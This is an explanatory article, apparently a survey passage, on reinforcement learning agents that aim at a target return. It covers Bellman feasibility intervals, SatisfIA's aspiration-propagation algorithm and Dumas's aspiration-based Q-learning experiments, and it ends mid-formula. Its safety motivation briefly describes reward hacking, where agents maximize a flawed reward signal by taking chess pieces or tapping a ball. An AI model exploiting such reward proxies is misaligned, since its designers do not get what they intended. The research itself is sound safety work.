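# Reinforcement Learning That Aims at a Target Return Instead of the Maximum

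## What it means to aim at a target return

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts step by step in an environment, learns how to behave from numerical rewards. The standard goal is to collect as much reward as possible. A smaller number of researchers instead give the agent a target and train it to collect about that much reward, at least that much, or that much on average. These goals lead to different behavior and need different algorithms. They all build on ordinary reinforcement learning, so this section starts there.

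### Rewards, returns and values

The agent's situation is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, or MDP, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything about the past that matters for the future. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one or, when the battery is low, recharge. It gets a reward of 1 for each can. Searching on a low battery may drain it completely, which gives a reward of −3 because somebody has to rescue the robot.

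A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. For the can robot, one policy is to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. Another has the robot search 10% of the time and recharge 90% of the time when the battery is low.

The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one run of the task. Many algorithms discount the return by multiplying a reward that lies k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the quicker route has the higher discounted return.

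A discount factor close to 1 mostly just makes a maximizer slightly favor earlier rewards. When an agent has a target return, discounting also changes how much reward the target represents. Ten apples picked one per step add up to 10 without discounting, but only to about 6.5 when γ is 0.9. At that rate of picking, an agent with a discounted target of 10 would have to go on forever. SatisfIA, a volunteer research project on non-maximizing agents led by Jobst Heitzig, avoids this problem in its post *Aspiration-based designs 2* by using the undiscounted sum, which the post calls "Total".

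Two functions describe a policy's expected return. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s onward. Sutton and Barto illustrate it with golf, where each stroke gives a reward of −1, so the value of a position is minus the number of strokes still to come. For a player who uses only a putter, that is −1 on the green and −6 at the tee. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. A small grid from Murphy's survey, a column of five cells, illustrates Q. The episode ends in the top cell, with a reward of 0, or in the bottom cell, with a reward of 1. Between them, from top to bottom, are s1, s2 and s3, where the agent can move up or down. If γ = 0.9 and the agent moves down from then on, moving down from s3 has a value of 1, and moving up has a value of 0.81 because the detour adds two steps.

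The Bellman equation ties the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. For the best possible policy it reads

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ],

where R(s, a) is the expected reward of the step and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. In the grid, the value of s3 is 1, so the value of s2 is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the value of s1 is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Put a minimum where the maximum stands and the same recursion yields the lowest expected return that any policy can produce. From s1 that is 0, since the agent can walk off the top. A maximizer has no use for the lower figure. An agent with a target needs both, because together they give the feasibility interval, the range of expected returns that it can attain at all. From s1 the interval runs from 0 to 0.81.

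Solving the Bellman equation directly requires the transition probabilities. Q-learning does without them. The agent keeps a table with one number for each state and action, and after every step it moves the relevant entry toward what it has just observed:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the next state and η is the learning rate. Suppose the grid table starts with all zeros and η is 1. In the first episode, nothing changes until the final move, from s3 into the goal, which sets Q(s3, down) to 1. In the second, the step from s2 to s3 earns no reward but leads to a cell with an entry of 1, so Q(s2, down) becomes 0.9. In the third, Q(s1, down) becomes 0.81. Throughout, the agent mostly takes the action with the highest entry and occasionally takes a random one. The entries in a table like this converge to the true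 best values as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably.

The maximum inside the bracket makes Q-learning a method for maximizers. An agent that aims for less than the highest possible return cannot assume that it will later take the highest-valued action.

### Why aim below the maximum

Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" states that every goal or purpose can be well thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal. But somebody has to write that signal, and it is often an imperfect stand-in for what they want. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take them even when doing so loses the game. In an example from Murphy's survey, a soccer player rewarded for touching the ball may learn to tap it repeatedly. The harder an agent maximizes such a signal, the more it can exploit the gap between the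 signal and the intention. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, give this as a reason not to maximize, along with the difficulty of combining many concerns into one number. The SatisfIA project would have a climate-managing system keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP, where a conventional design would maximize some function of the two. There are serious objections to the idea that a target removes the danger, and Goodhart's law, which the project cites in its own support, is usually worded as a warning about measures that become targets.

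Another, more ordinary reason to aim at a target return is that many tasks come with a target level. *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (2024) mentions power control and inventory management, where the first priority is to keep supply above a threshold.

### Five goals that are easy to confuse

Write G for the return of an episode, E[G] for its expected value under a policy, and c for the stated level. An agent could have any of these goals:

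1. Make E[G] as large as possible.
2. Make E[G] at least c.
3. Make E[G] equal to c.
4. Keep G itself close to c, for instance by minimizing the average distance E|G − c|.
5. Make the probability that G reaches c as large as possible.

Suppose the level is 10 and the agent makes a single choice. It can get 8 for sure, 13 for sure, or a fair coin flip between 0 and 20. It can also randomize among the three. The last row of the table shows one such mixture.

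| Option | Expected return | Average distance from 10 | Chance of at least 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 for sure | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 13 for sure | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Coin flip, 0 or 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 8 with probability 0.6, 13 with probability 0.4 | 10 | 2.4 | 0.4 |

The maximizer takes the 13. So does the agent that maximizes its chance of reaching 10, since only the 13 is certain to get there. An agent that minimizes average distance takes the 8, which misses by 2 where the 13 misses by 3. An agent that must have an expected return of exactly 10 cannot simply take the 8 or the 13. It can flip the coin, or it can take the 8 with probability 0.6 and the 13 with probability 0.4, because 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 13 = 10. More generally, it can use any lottery over the three options in which the chance of the 8 is one and a half times the chance of the 13. An agent that needs an expected return of at least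 10 has the widest choice. It can use any lottery in which the chance of the 13 is at least two thirds of the chance of the 8, including the 13 alone or the coin flip alone.

Meeting a goal in expectation guarantees little about any single episode. The coin flip has an expected return of exactly 10, but it never returns 10, and its average distance from the target is by far the worst in the table. Sometimes that is acceptable. *Aspiration-based designs 2* describes a household robot that buys apples once a week. The family eats about 21 apples a week and likes to keep 5 in reserve, so with x apples in the house it asks for 21 + (5 − x) in expectation. If the robot buys too few one week, the family asks for more the next, and over many weeks the errors tend to average out. The same instruction would work poorly for a one-off purchase. Even for weekly shopping, the 60/40 mixture would be better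 than the coin, since it also averages 10 and is never off by more than 3. But the goal itself doesn't favor the mixture, so a designer who cares about the difference has to add a secondary criterion for choosing among the policies that hit the target. The SatisfIA researchers want to use that freedom for safety.

Changing the target level separates the goals further. At 15, the maximizer still takes the 13, but the threshold-seeker switches to the coin because only the coin can reach 15. The distance-minimizer moves from the 8 to the 13. The feasibility interval for the expected return runs from 8 to 13, because no mixture of the options averages less than 8 or more than 13. An expected return of 15 is therefore impossible, whether the instruction is "exactly" or "at least". At a level of 5, any choice satisfies "at least", but "exactly" is still impossible.

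The fourth goal also needs a definition of "closeness", such as average distance from the target or average squared distance. In the original example, the 8 is closest by either measure. But suppose we add an option that returns 10 nine times out of ten and otherwise 0. Its average distance is 1, compared with 2 for the 8, so it is closer by the first measure. The 8 is closer by the second, with an average squared distance of 4 compared with 10, because squaring gives more weight to the new option's rare large miss.

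The difference between "at least c" and "exactly c" matters most to people who worry about maximizing. A maximizer satisfies "at least c" whenever any policy does, so the instruction still permits maximizing. The SatisfIA project calls this the satisficing approach and rejects it for that reason. (Elsewhere "satisficing", Herbert Simon's word, often means ending a search once an option is good enough, and the literature on satisficing regret builds on that sense.) Requiring an expected return of exactly c excludes the maximizer unless c is the top of the feasibility interval. But an exact target treats a surplus as a failure, which is fine for apples or a room's temperature and would be perverse for the number of patients a hospital cures. The project therefore uses the term "evaluation measures" for quantities where it does not assume that more is better.

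### Two of the target goals are still maximization

Keeping the return close to a level and maximizing the chance of reaching it are both still maximization problems, but the quantity being maximized is no longer the expected return. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) writes both in the same form as standard reinforcement learning, as the expected value of some function f of the return. If x is the amount by which the return exceeds the level, then f(x) = x gives the ordinary maximizer, and f(x) = −|x| gives the agent that minimizes average distance from the level. The threshold-seeker has an f equal to 1 when x is above zero and 0 otherwise. For any goal of this form, a mixture's score is the weighted average of the scores of the options in it, so randomizing never beats the best single option. In the table,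 the 60/40 mixture has an average distance of 2.4, which lies between the distances of its two options, 2 and 3.

These goals are harder to solve than the standard one, even though they share its form. An agent that maximizes return can ignore the rewards it has already received, because they add the same constant to the return of every plan. An agent trying to finish near 10 has to take them into account. If it has received 9 so far, it should prefer a step with a reward of 1, but if it is in the same state and has received 5, it should prefer a step with a reward of 5. Its choice depends on the remaining target, which is the target level minus the rewards already received. Ávila Pires and colleagues provide this information by adding a running total, which they call the stock, to the state.

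Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, considered an agent that maximizes the probability of meeting a target T when T itself is uncertain. They proved that no observer could tell such an agent from one that maximizes expected utility in accordance with Savage's axioms, a standard set of conditions for consistent choice under uncertainty. The utility of an outcome x is the probability that x is at least T. Suppose the target in the example is not fixed at 10 but is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20, whatever the agent does. A return of x then meets it with probability x/20. The 8 meets the target with probability 0.4, the 13 with probability 0.65, and the coin with probability 0.5, so the agent ranks the options as a maximizer would. A target in an agent's instructions is therefore weak evidence that the agent does anything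 other than maximize.

The two goals about the expected return, "at least c" and "exactly c", are instead conditions that a policy either meets or fails. When c lies strictly inside the feasibility interval, many policies meet them, and the difficulty is finding one without resorting to something like the coin flip. In a task with many steps, the agent can use aspiration propagation, recomputing its aim after each action and each observed state so that the original expectation still holds.

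## Planning for an exact expected return

SatisfIA's basic algorithm uses aspiration propagation to make the expected return equal a stated number. Jobst Heitzig, Simon Dima and Simon Fischer describe it in a post in Heitzig's series *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (2024). The agent starts with a world model, which gives the probability of every consequence of every action, and uses it to plan what to do without trial and error.

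*Aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction* explains that the researchers first modified standard learning algorithms and ran into difficulties that had more to do with learning than with targets. They switched to planning so that they could study the decision rule by itself. They assume that the agent already has a fixed and sufficiently good world model, though they don't expect any real agent to have a perfect one.

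The world model has to be an acyclic MDP with finitely many states, where acyclic means that no state can occur twice in an episode. Most tasks contain loops. For example, a robot can go to the door and come back. Adding the time to the state removes these loops, because being at the door at noon and being there at 12:05 are then different states. This works for any task with a deadline.

### Which targets are feasible

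Before it acts, the agent calculates the feasibility interval of every state and every action by solving the Bellman equation twice, once with a maximum and once with a minimum:

Qmax(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + Vmax(s′) ], Vmax(s) = max over a of Qmax(s, a),

Qmin(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + Vmin(s′) ], Vmin(s) = min over a of Qmin(s, a).

Here r(s, a, s′) is the expected reward of the step, and rewards are not discounted. Vmin and Vmax are 0 at the final states, so the agent can start there and work backward. The feasibility interval of a state s is [Vmin(s), Vmax(s)], and that of an action a in s is [Qmin(s, a), Qmax(s, a)].

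The researchers illustrate this with a very small version of the apple-shopping task. The robot starts at home and can walk to the market, take public transport or stay at home all day. Walking always gets it to the market, while public transport gets it there with probability 2/3. Otherwise, the market has closed and the robot returns with nothing. At the market, it buys either one or two packs of three apples.

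From the market, the interval runs from 3 to 6. Walking always leads there, so its interval is also 3 to 6. For public transport, the lower end is 2/3 × 3 = 2 and the upper end is 2/3 × 6 = 4. (These are averages. The robot can't come home with 2 or 4 apples on any particular day.) Staying at home gives 0, so the interval for the starting state runs from 0 to 6.

### A lottery between two extremes

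Suppose the household asks for 2.5 apples in expectation. The robot can comply trivially by choosing once at random between two policies at the start of the day. With probability 5/12 it follows the maximizing policy, which is to walk to the market and buy two packs. Otherwise it follows the minimizing policy and stays at home. The expected number of apples is 5/12 × 6 = 2.5.

The same method works for any target c in the feasibility interval [Vmin, Vmax]. The agent maximizes expected return with probability (c − Vmin)/(Vmax − Vmin) and otherwise minimizes it. No policy can attain a target outside the interval.

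The lottery would be a terrible way to choose actions. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer imagine an agent that has to restore the Earth's climate to its pre-industrial state and measures success by the global mean temperature. It could choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with the probabilities set so that the expected temperature is exactly right.

*Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019) also randomizes over whole policies. The agent draws one policy before its first action and follows it for the entire episode. The method seeks a distribution over policies whose expected discounted results fall in a given target set. The individual policies may be moderate or extreme, since the goal concerns only their average results.

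The agent could instead choose at random at every step between the action with the highest Qmax and the one with the lowest Qmin, but this would help only a little. Some fixed probability of choosing the first action gives the right expected return, since the expected return moves continuously from Vmin to Vmax as that probability goes from 0 to 1. But it is unclear how to calculate the right probability in practice. The agent's total return over a long episode might be less extreme, but it would still take an extreme action at every step.

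### The algorithm

The SatisfIA algorithm looks for intermediate actions instead. Write e(s) for the agent's aspiration in state s, meaning the expected return that it should still collect from there. At the start this is the target. In each state, the agent does the following:

1. It gives every action a an aspiration e(s, a), which is the value in that action's feasibility interval closest to e(s). If e(s) lies in the interval, the aspiration stays the same. If e(s) lies outside, the aspiration becomes the nearer end of the interval.
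2. It picks an under-achieving action a−, whose aspiration is at most e(s), and an over-achieving action a+, whose aspiration is at least e(s).
3. It calculates p = [e(s) − e(s, a−)] / [e(s, a+) − e(s, a−)]. It takes a+ with probability p and a− otherwise. If both aspirations equal e(s), any p will do, and the researchers use 1/2.
4. It observes the next state s′. It calculates the relative position of the chosen action's aspiration in that action's interval, λ = [e(s, a) − Qmin(s, a)] / [Qmax(s, a) − Qmin(s, a)], and takes the same relative position in the interval of the new state: e(s′) = Vmin(s′) + λ · [Vmax(s′) − Vmin(s′)].

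Step 2 never fails. The minimizing action's interval starts at Vmin(s), which is no higher than e(s), so that action's aspiration can't exceed e(s). Similarly, the maximizing action always qualifies as a+. There are usually other candidates too, and the agent may use any rule to choose among them, including one about safety.

With a target of 2.5 apples, step 1 gives walking an aspiration of 3, the bottom of its interval. Public transport keeps 2.5, which is within its interval, and staying at home gets 0. Suppose the robot picks staying at home as a− and walking as a+. Then it walks with probability p = (2.5 − 0)/(3 − 0) = 5/6. If it walks, it reaches the market with an aspiration of 3 and buys one pack.

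Suppose the robot picks public transport as a+ instead. The aspiration of that action is exactly 2.5, so p is 1 and the robot takes public transport. In the interval from 2 to 4, 2.5 lies a quarter of the way up, so if the robot gets to the market in time, its new aspiration lies a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. If it doesn't, the new aspiration is 0. The aspiration at the market has to be higher than 2.5 to make up for the trips that fail (2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5). To average 3.75 at the market, the robot buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise.

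Both plans average 2.5 apples, as the lottery does, but they distribute them differently:

| Plan | 0 apples | 3 apples | 6 apples | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery between maximizing and minimizing | 7/12 | 0 | 5/12 | 3.0 |
| Walk or stay at home | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Public transport | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2.1 |

With a target of 3.5, walking and public transport can both keep the full aspiration, and a coin toss decides between them. After walking, the aspiration at the market is still 3.5. After public transport it is 5.25, because 3.5 lies three quarters of the way from 2 to 4.

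### Why the average comes out right

The agent never acquires an aspiration it cannot meet, because step 1 keeps each action's aspiration within that action's feasibility interval and step 4 places the new aspiration within the next state's interval.

The rest of the proof works backward from the end of the episode. In a final state, the aspiration is 0 and so is the return still to come. Now take an earlier state s, and suppose that the agent meets its aspiration in expectation from every state that can follow. After action a, its expected return is

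Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + (1 − λ) · Vmin(s′) + λ · Vmax(s′) ].

The value of λ depends on the action and its aspiration, but not on the next state. The sum therefore splits into two parts, (1 − λ) · Qmin(s, a) and λ · Qmax(s, a). Since λ is the relative position of e(s, a) between Qmin and Qmax, the two parts add up to e(s, a). Averaging over the two candidate actions then gives (1 − p) · e(s, a−) + p · e(s, a+), which equals e(s) by the choice of p in step 3. So the agent meets its aspiration from s as well. Repeating the argument back to the first state proves that the expected return equals the target.

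The proof requires the model's transition probabilities and expected rewards to be correct and the initial target to be feasible. The agent must also know its state at every step and be able to randomize with the probabilities it has calculated. The researchers believe the general idea would carry over to tasks with loops or without an end, provided the expected returns remain well defined. The proof puts no further condition on the choice of a− and a+, so a designer can change the rule for choosing them without affecting the expected return.

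The calculation takes little compute relative to the size of the model. Searching through every possible policy would quickly become impractical, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. According to Dima and colleagues, preparing for an episode in their more general version takes time proportional to the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state. Each step then takes time proportional to the number of actions, regardless of the number of states. A realistic world model can still have far too many states to list, which is one reason to want learned versions.

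### Needless coin tosses

In step 1, the agent could instead put the aspiration at the same relative position in each action's interval as it has in the state's interval, rather than moving it as little as possible. The proof would still hold, but the results would vary more.

Suppose the robot can buy zero or one apple a day for two days, and the target is one apple. On the first day the feasibility interval runs from 0 to 2, with the target in the middle. Buying nothing has an interval from 0 to 1, so it gets an aspiration of 0.5. Buying an apple has an interval from 1 to 2, so it gets an aspiration of 1.5. The robot tosses a coin to choose between them. Either way, its aspiration for the second day is 0.5, so it tosses a coin again. It ends with 0, 1 or 2 apples with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, although it could easily have bought exactly one.

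Under the original rule, the aspiration for both actions stays at 1, because 1 lies in both intervals. If the robot buys nothing on the first day, its aspiration is still 1 on the second day and it buys an apple. If it buys an apple then, its aspiration drops to 0 and it stops, so it gets one apple either way. In a 100-day version with a target of 50, the original rule would produce exactly 50 apples every time, while the coin-tossing robot's total would have a standard deviation of 5.

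The coin-tossing rule helps keep the agent away from the ends of the interval by fixing the aspiration's relative position. An aspiration at either end commits the agent to an extreme policy for the rest of the episode, because only a minimizer attains the lower end and only a maximizer attains the upper end. The original rule can quickly move the aspiration to an end. In the 100-day task, a robot that buys nothing for the first 50 days has to buy an apple on every remaining day.

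The problem is worst when neither candidate's interval contains the current aspiration. If the agent takes the over-achieving action a+, its next aspiration is at the bottom of that action's interval, so it minimizes expected return from then on. If it takes the under-achieving action a−, its next aspiration is at the top of the interval, so it maximizes from then on. This is harmless in the shopping task, where minimizing after the walk means buying one pack. In a task with more dangerous options, it could bring back some of the behavior the algorithm was supposed to avoid.

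One remedy is to calculate the intervals from two more moderate reference policies instead of the maximizing and minimizing ones. Dima and colleagues show that propagation still works for any target between the expected returns of the two reference policies. However, this narrows the range of targets the robot can accept. For example, if the lower reference policy is to walk to the market and buy one pack, the robot can no longer accept a target below 3.

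### A correct average with a wide spread

The theorem covers only the expected return, not how far individual episodes stray from it. In the shopping task, some of this spread is unavoidable because apples come in packs of three, but the choice of candidate actions also affects it. Taking public transport has almost twice the standard deviation of randomizing between walking and staying at home because the transport is unreliable, even though its aspiration matches the target exactly and it needs no coin toss at the start.

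The agent can estimate the spread in advance. Dima and colleagues give a recursion for the expected square of the return, here written for a single measure:

M(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [ r² + 2r · e(s′) + M(s′) ],

where r is the reward of the step and M(s′) is the expected square of the return from s′ onward. The variance is M(s, a) − e(s, a)². For public transport, M at the market is 3/4 × 9 + 1/4 × 36 = 15.75. Multiplying by 2/3 gives 10.5, and subtracting 2.5² leaves a variance of 4.25. The recursion depends on how the agent will choose its candidate actions later, so it has to calculate its own future policy first.

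Some of the spread comes from how step 4 handles chance. The new aspiration is the old one minus the reward received, and so equals the remaining target, when an action has only one possible consequence, but the two can differ when chance is involved. Suppose an action brings the robot either 0 or 2 apples with equal probability, after which it can add 0, 1 or 2 more. The robot could hit a target of 2 every time by adding two apples after getting 0 and none after getting 2. But the action's feasibility interval runs from 1 to 3, with the target in the middle, so in both cases the new aspiration is the middle of the next interval, which is 1. If the robot then adds exactly one apple, it ends up with either 1 or 3, so it gets 2 on average but never exactly 2.

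### When the world model is wrong

The theorem's guarantee also does not cover an agent whose world model is incorrect. Suppose public transport reaches the market in time on only one trip in three, but the model's probability is still 2/3. The robot that relies on it continues to aim for 3.75 apples at the market and brings home 1.25 on average, half of what the household requested. A single trip would not reveal the error, because 0, 3 and 6 apples are all possible outcomes in the model too. A robot that randomizes between walking and staying at home would be unaffected. The average can also fall short if the model overestimates what is attainable. If the market has only one pack left, the robot with an aspiration of 3.75 gets 3, and its average falls to 2 even if the transport is as reliable as in the model.

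Small errors in the model can add up over a long task. The simulation lemma gives an upper limit on how far a policy's value in the model can be from its value in the real environment. In the version in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the part of this limit that comes from errors in the transition probabilities grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). It grows this fast because an error can occur at every step, and each one can affect everything after it. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 lengthens the effective horizon from 10 steps to 100, so the same errors make this part 100 times larger. Errors in the predicted rewards do less damage. SatisfIA's return has no discount factor, so the length of the episode plays the role of the effective horizon.

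These are worst cases, and the usual limit is looser than necessary. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives a limit that is exact, including the constant factors, and grows less than proportionally with the error in the transition probabilities. Applying it still requires knowing how inaccurate the model is.

When a task recurs, the people giving the instructions can correct for some of this. For example, the household with the weekly apple order asks for more when its stock is low. If the robot delivers only 90% of the request on average, the stock before each trip settles at about 2.7 apples instead of the intended 5.

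## Learning to hit a target by Q-learning

Before SatisfIA turned to planning, its researchers tried to build agents that learn to hit a target by trial and error, without a world model. Clément Dumas did this work in 2023, during a two-month bachelor's internship with Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. Dumas's August 2023 internship report, *Satisficing Reinforcement learning*, gives the fullest account, and Dumas's project page, *Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning*, links to the code. "Satisficing" here means having an expected return equal to the target, not just at least as high. Dumas found the results promising in the simplest test environment but judged the method too unstable to be an alternative to ordinary Q-learning.

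In the comments under *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, a blog post about the same work, a reader worried that a powerful agent might go to unreasonable lengths to make sure it harvested exactly the requested number of apples. The researchers replied that the agent only has to get the average right over many trials, regardless of how likely it is to harvest exactly that number.

### Aiming a fixed fraction of the way up

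Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the highest-valued action in the next state. Dumas's simplest change is to assume something less than the highest. The designer picks a number λ between 0 and 1, which Dumas calls the local relative aspiration, and in every state the agent aims for the point that lies this fraction of the way from the lowest action value to the highest:

e(s) = min over a of Q(s, a) + λ · [ max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a) ].

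If some action has exactly this value, the agent takes it. Otherwise it randomizes between the actions with the nearest values above and below, with probabilities that make the average value e(s). Suppose a state has three actions with values of 0, 4 and 10. With λ = 0.4, the agent aims for 4 and always takes the second action. With λ = 0.7, it aims for 7 and chooses the second or third action with equal probability.

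The learning rule is the one for Q-learning with e(s′) in place of the maximum:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · [ r + γ · e(s′) − Q(s, a) ].

Setting λ to 1 gives back ordinary Q-learning, and setting it to 0 gives an agent that minimizes its return.

Dumas credits another intern with a proof that the table converges for every λ. A fairly simple argument shows why when the discount factor γ is below 1. If the entries of two tables differ by at most 1, then in any state their highest entries also differ by at most 1, and so do their lowest entries and any value a fixed fraction of the way between them. The update multiplies that difference by γ, so repeated updates bring the two tables together. Ordinary Q-learning converges for the same reason.

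The designer generally can't predict the expected return from λ alone. This is possible in a bandit, a task in which actions affect the reward but not the next state, because the expected return is then a linear function of λ. For example, λ = 0.3 produces an expected return 30% of the way from the lowest to the highest. Dumas gives a very small MDP in which the relationship is not linear. In the first state, the agent can either end the episode with nothing or move on to a second state, where it can get 0 or 20. In the second state it aims for 20λ, so it takes the 20 with probability λ. Moving on is therefore worth 20λ and ending the episode is worth 0, so the agent moves on with probability λ. Its expected return is 20λ², which for λ = 0.5 is 5 rather than the halfway value of 10. If the agent had to pass ten such choices in a row to get the 20, its expected return with the same λ would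 be about 0.02.

A designer could train agents with many values of λ to find which value produces the desired return, but would have to repeat this for each new environment. Without this search, the designer knows only that an agent with λ below 1 does not fully maximize. Such an agent might still come close enough to the maximum to exploit a flawed reward.

A fixed λ also makes the agent randomize unnecessarily. In the two-day apple task from the previous section, the robot would need λ = 0.5 to average one apple, and would toss a coin on both days. To get exactly one apple, it would need λ = 1 on the first day and λ = 0 on the second.

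### Subtracting each reward from the target

Dumas's next agents start with a target for the whole episode and change their aspiration as they go. The obvious way to do this is what the report calls a "hard update", which subtracts each reward from the aspiration:

e(s′) = [ e(s) − r ] / γ.

This is the remaining target. We divide by γ because the next state's values discount future rewards by one step less. Transformer-based policies update their target, called the "return-to-go", in much the same way.

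The agent can miss its target on average if a reward pushes the remaining target outside the feasible range. In Dumas's counterexample, γ is 1, the target is 10 and the agent knows all the rewards. Its first action leads to one of two states with equal probability. In one, it has already received 15, so its remaining target is −5. It has no way to lose 5, so it finishes with 15. In the other, it has received 1, so it aims for 9 more, gets it and finishes with 10. Its average return is therefore 12.5, which is above the target.

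To average 10, the agent would have to finish the second branch with only 5, to offset a surplus in the branch it did not reach. A hard update never does this, because it considers only the rewards in the current episode. This can also be an advantage, because hard updates can keep individual episodes close to the target even though they don't guarantee the right average. They would do so for the previous section's robot that gets 0 or 2 apples by chance.

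### Aspiration rescaling

Dumas guarantees the average by keeping the aspiration at the same relative position between a lower and an upper value, and calls this aspiration rescaling. The method later became step 4 of the planning algorithm, and the proof is essentially the same as for the planning guarantee.

The difficulty is that a learning agent has to get the upper and lower values from experience. They are

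Qhigh(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ],

Qlow(s, a) = E[ r + γ · min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ].

Qhigh is the expected return if the agent takes action a, then takes the highest-valued action in the next state, and afterward goes back to its own policy. The planner's Qmax instead assumes that the agent maximizes for the rest of the episode. Calculating Qhigh and Qlow from Q would require the probabilities of the possible next states. The agent doesn't have these, so it learns Qhigh and Qlow as two additional tables.

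At each step, it calculates

λ = [ Q(s, a) − Qlow(s, a) ] / [ Qhigh(s, a) − Qlow(s, a) ]

and sets its new aspiration to the point a fraction λ of the way from the lowest to the highest value of Q in s′. It then updates all three tables. Qlow moves toward the reward plus the discounted lowest value in s′, Qhigh toward the reward plus the discounted highest value, and Q toward the reward plus the discounted point in between.

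The agent learns Qlow and Qhigh from Q, and learns Q using a λ calculated from all three. The policy also depends on Q and determines what experience the agent gets next. Dumas expected this circularity to make learning unstable. To keep the agent from swinging between very high and very low aspirations, the report adds a smoothing parameter μ, which mixes the previous λ into the one used for the update. With μ = 0 there is no smoothing, and with μ = 1 the new λ has no effect on the update.

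Another problem with this design is that Q has only one entry for each state and action. The agent may reach the same state with different aspirations, depending on its luck so far, and the return it collects from there depends on its aspiration. A single entry therefore has to cover all of these cases.

### Training the bounds separately

At the end of the internship, Dumas realized that the proof also works with bounds taken from the values of other policies. The agent can learn a table Q− for the lower bound, with a fixed local relative aspiration λ−, and a table Q+ for the upper bound, with a larger fixed aspiration λ+. Neither table depends on the other or on the target, so the circularity disappears.

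The agent now calculates Q instead of learning it. Given an aspiration e, it sets the value of each action to the point between Q−(s, a) and Q+(s, a) that is closest to e. If e lies between these bounds, the expected return equals e, and otherwise it is as close as the bounds allow. The agent then picks an action at random, with probabilities that give the right average, and rescales its aspiration between the two bounds for the next state.

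This is nearly the planning algorithm with learned values instead of calculated ones, and it has some of the same advantages. The designer can change the target without retraining the agent, and can choose among the suitable lotteries by other criteria, such as safety. If λ− is above 0 and λ+ is below 1, the bounds also come from more moderate policies than the minimizing and maximizing ones. Any learning algorithm can supply the bounds, as long as the values the agent needs lie between them.

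### The experiments

All of the reported results use deep Q-networks (DQNs), in which a neural network rather than a table estimates the action values. A DQN stores its past experience and trains on random samples of it. It calculates the values it learns from with an older, periodically updated copy of the network. Dumas used the default network from Stable Baselines3, a standard software library, and named the three kinds of agent LRA-DQN (fixed λ), AR-DQN (aspiration rescaling) and LRAR-DQN (separately trained bounds).

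There were three environments, with rewards scaled so that the best policy has a return of 1:

- In the iterated bandit, the agent chooses one of several arms in each of a fixed number of rounds. Each arm pays a fixed amount plus random noise. The agent observes only how many rounds it has played.
- In the boat-racing gridworld, the agent gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and loses 1 point for any other move. Circling the course is one of the best strategies.
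- In the empty grid, the agent has to cross a room to a goal square in the far corner. It gets 1 minus 0.9 times the fraction of the allowed steps that it used, or nothing if it runs out of time.

The empty grid is the hardest to learn because the only reward comes at the end. Intermediate targets are also rather odd there, because to get an unscaled reward of 0.55 in a single episode, the agent has to reach the goal exactly halfway through the allotted time.

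Unless otherwise stated, each result is an average over 10 training runs, with 100 evaluations of each trained agent.

The agents with a fixed λ behaved much as the theory predicts. In the bandit, the average return rose linearly with λ. The relationship looked quadratic in boat racing and in the empty grid, though the empty grid results were very noisy and dropped at λ = 1. Since λ = 1 is ordinary maximization, the drop suggests a problem with DQN itself. Dumas found that a standard DQN was also unstable in this environment and did not have time to tune it.

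Aspiration rescaling did worse than hard updates. Early in training, the networks' estimates were far too low, so rescaling produced bad strategies. As the agent explored less and less, it got stuck with them. In the bandit, the low estimates made it too pessimistic about what it could attain. Dumas corrected for this by adding the gap between the old aspiration and the estimated value of the chosen action to the new aspiration:

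e(s′) = [ e(s) − Q(s, a) ] / γ + rescaled aspiration.

The added term averages zero if the estimates are accurate. If they are too low, the agent carries the apparent shortfall forward. But the correction made the agent maximize reward at the start of training, when nearly every target looked out of reach. In the bandit, it overshot every target. Later in training, it learned to avoid reward toward the end of each episode, and its average return gradually fell to about the target.

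To compare the two methods, Dumas introduced a parameter ρ that blends them, with ρ = 0 for pure hard updates and ρ = 1 for corrected rescaling. For each combination of ρ and μ, Dumas trained agents on 10 different targets and calculated the error as

√[ (1/n) · Σ (average return − target)² ],

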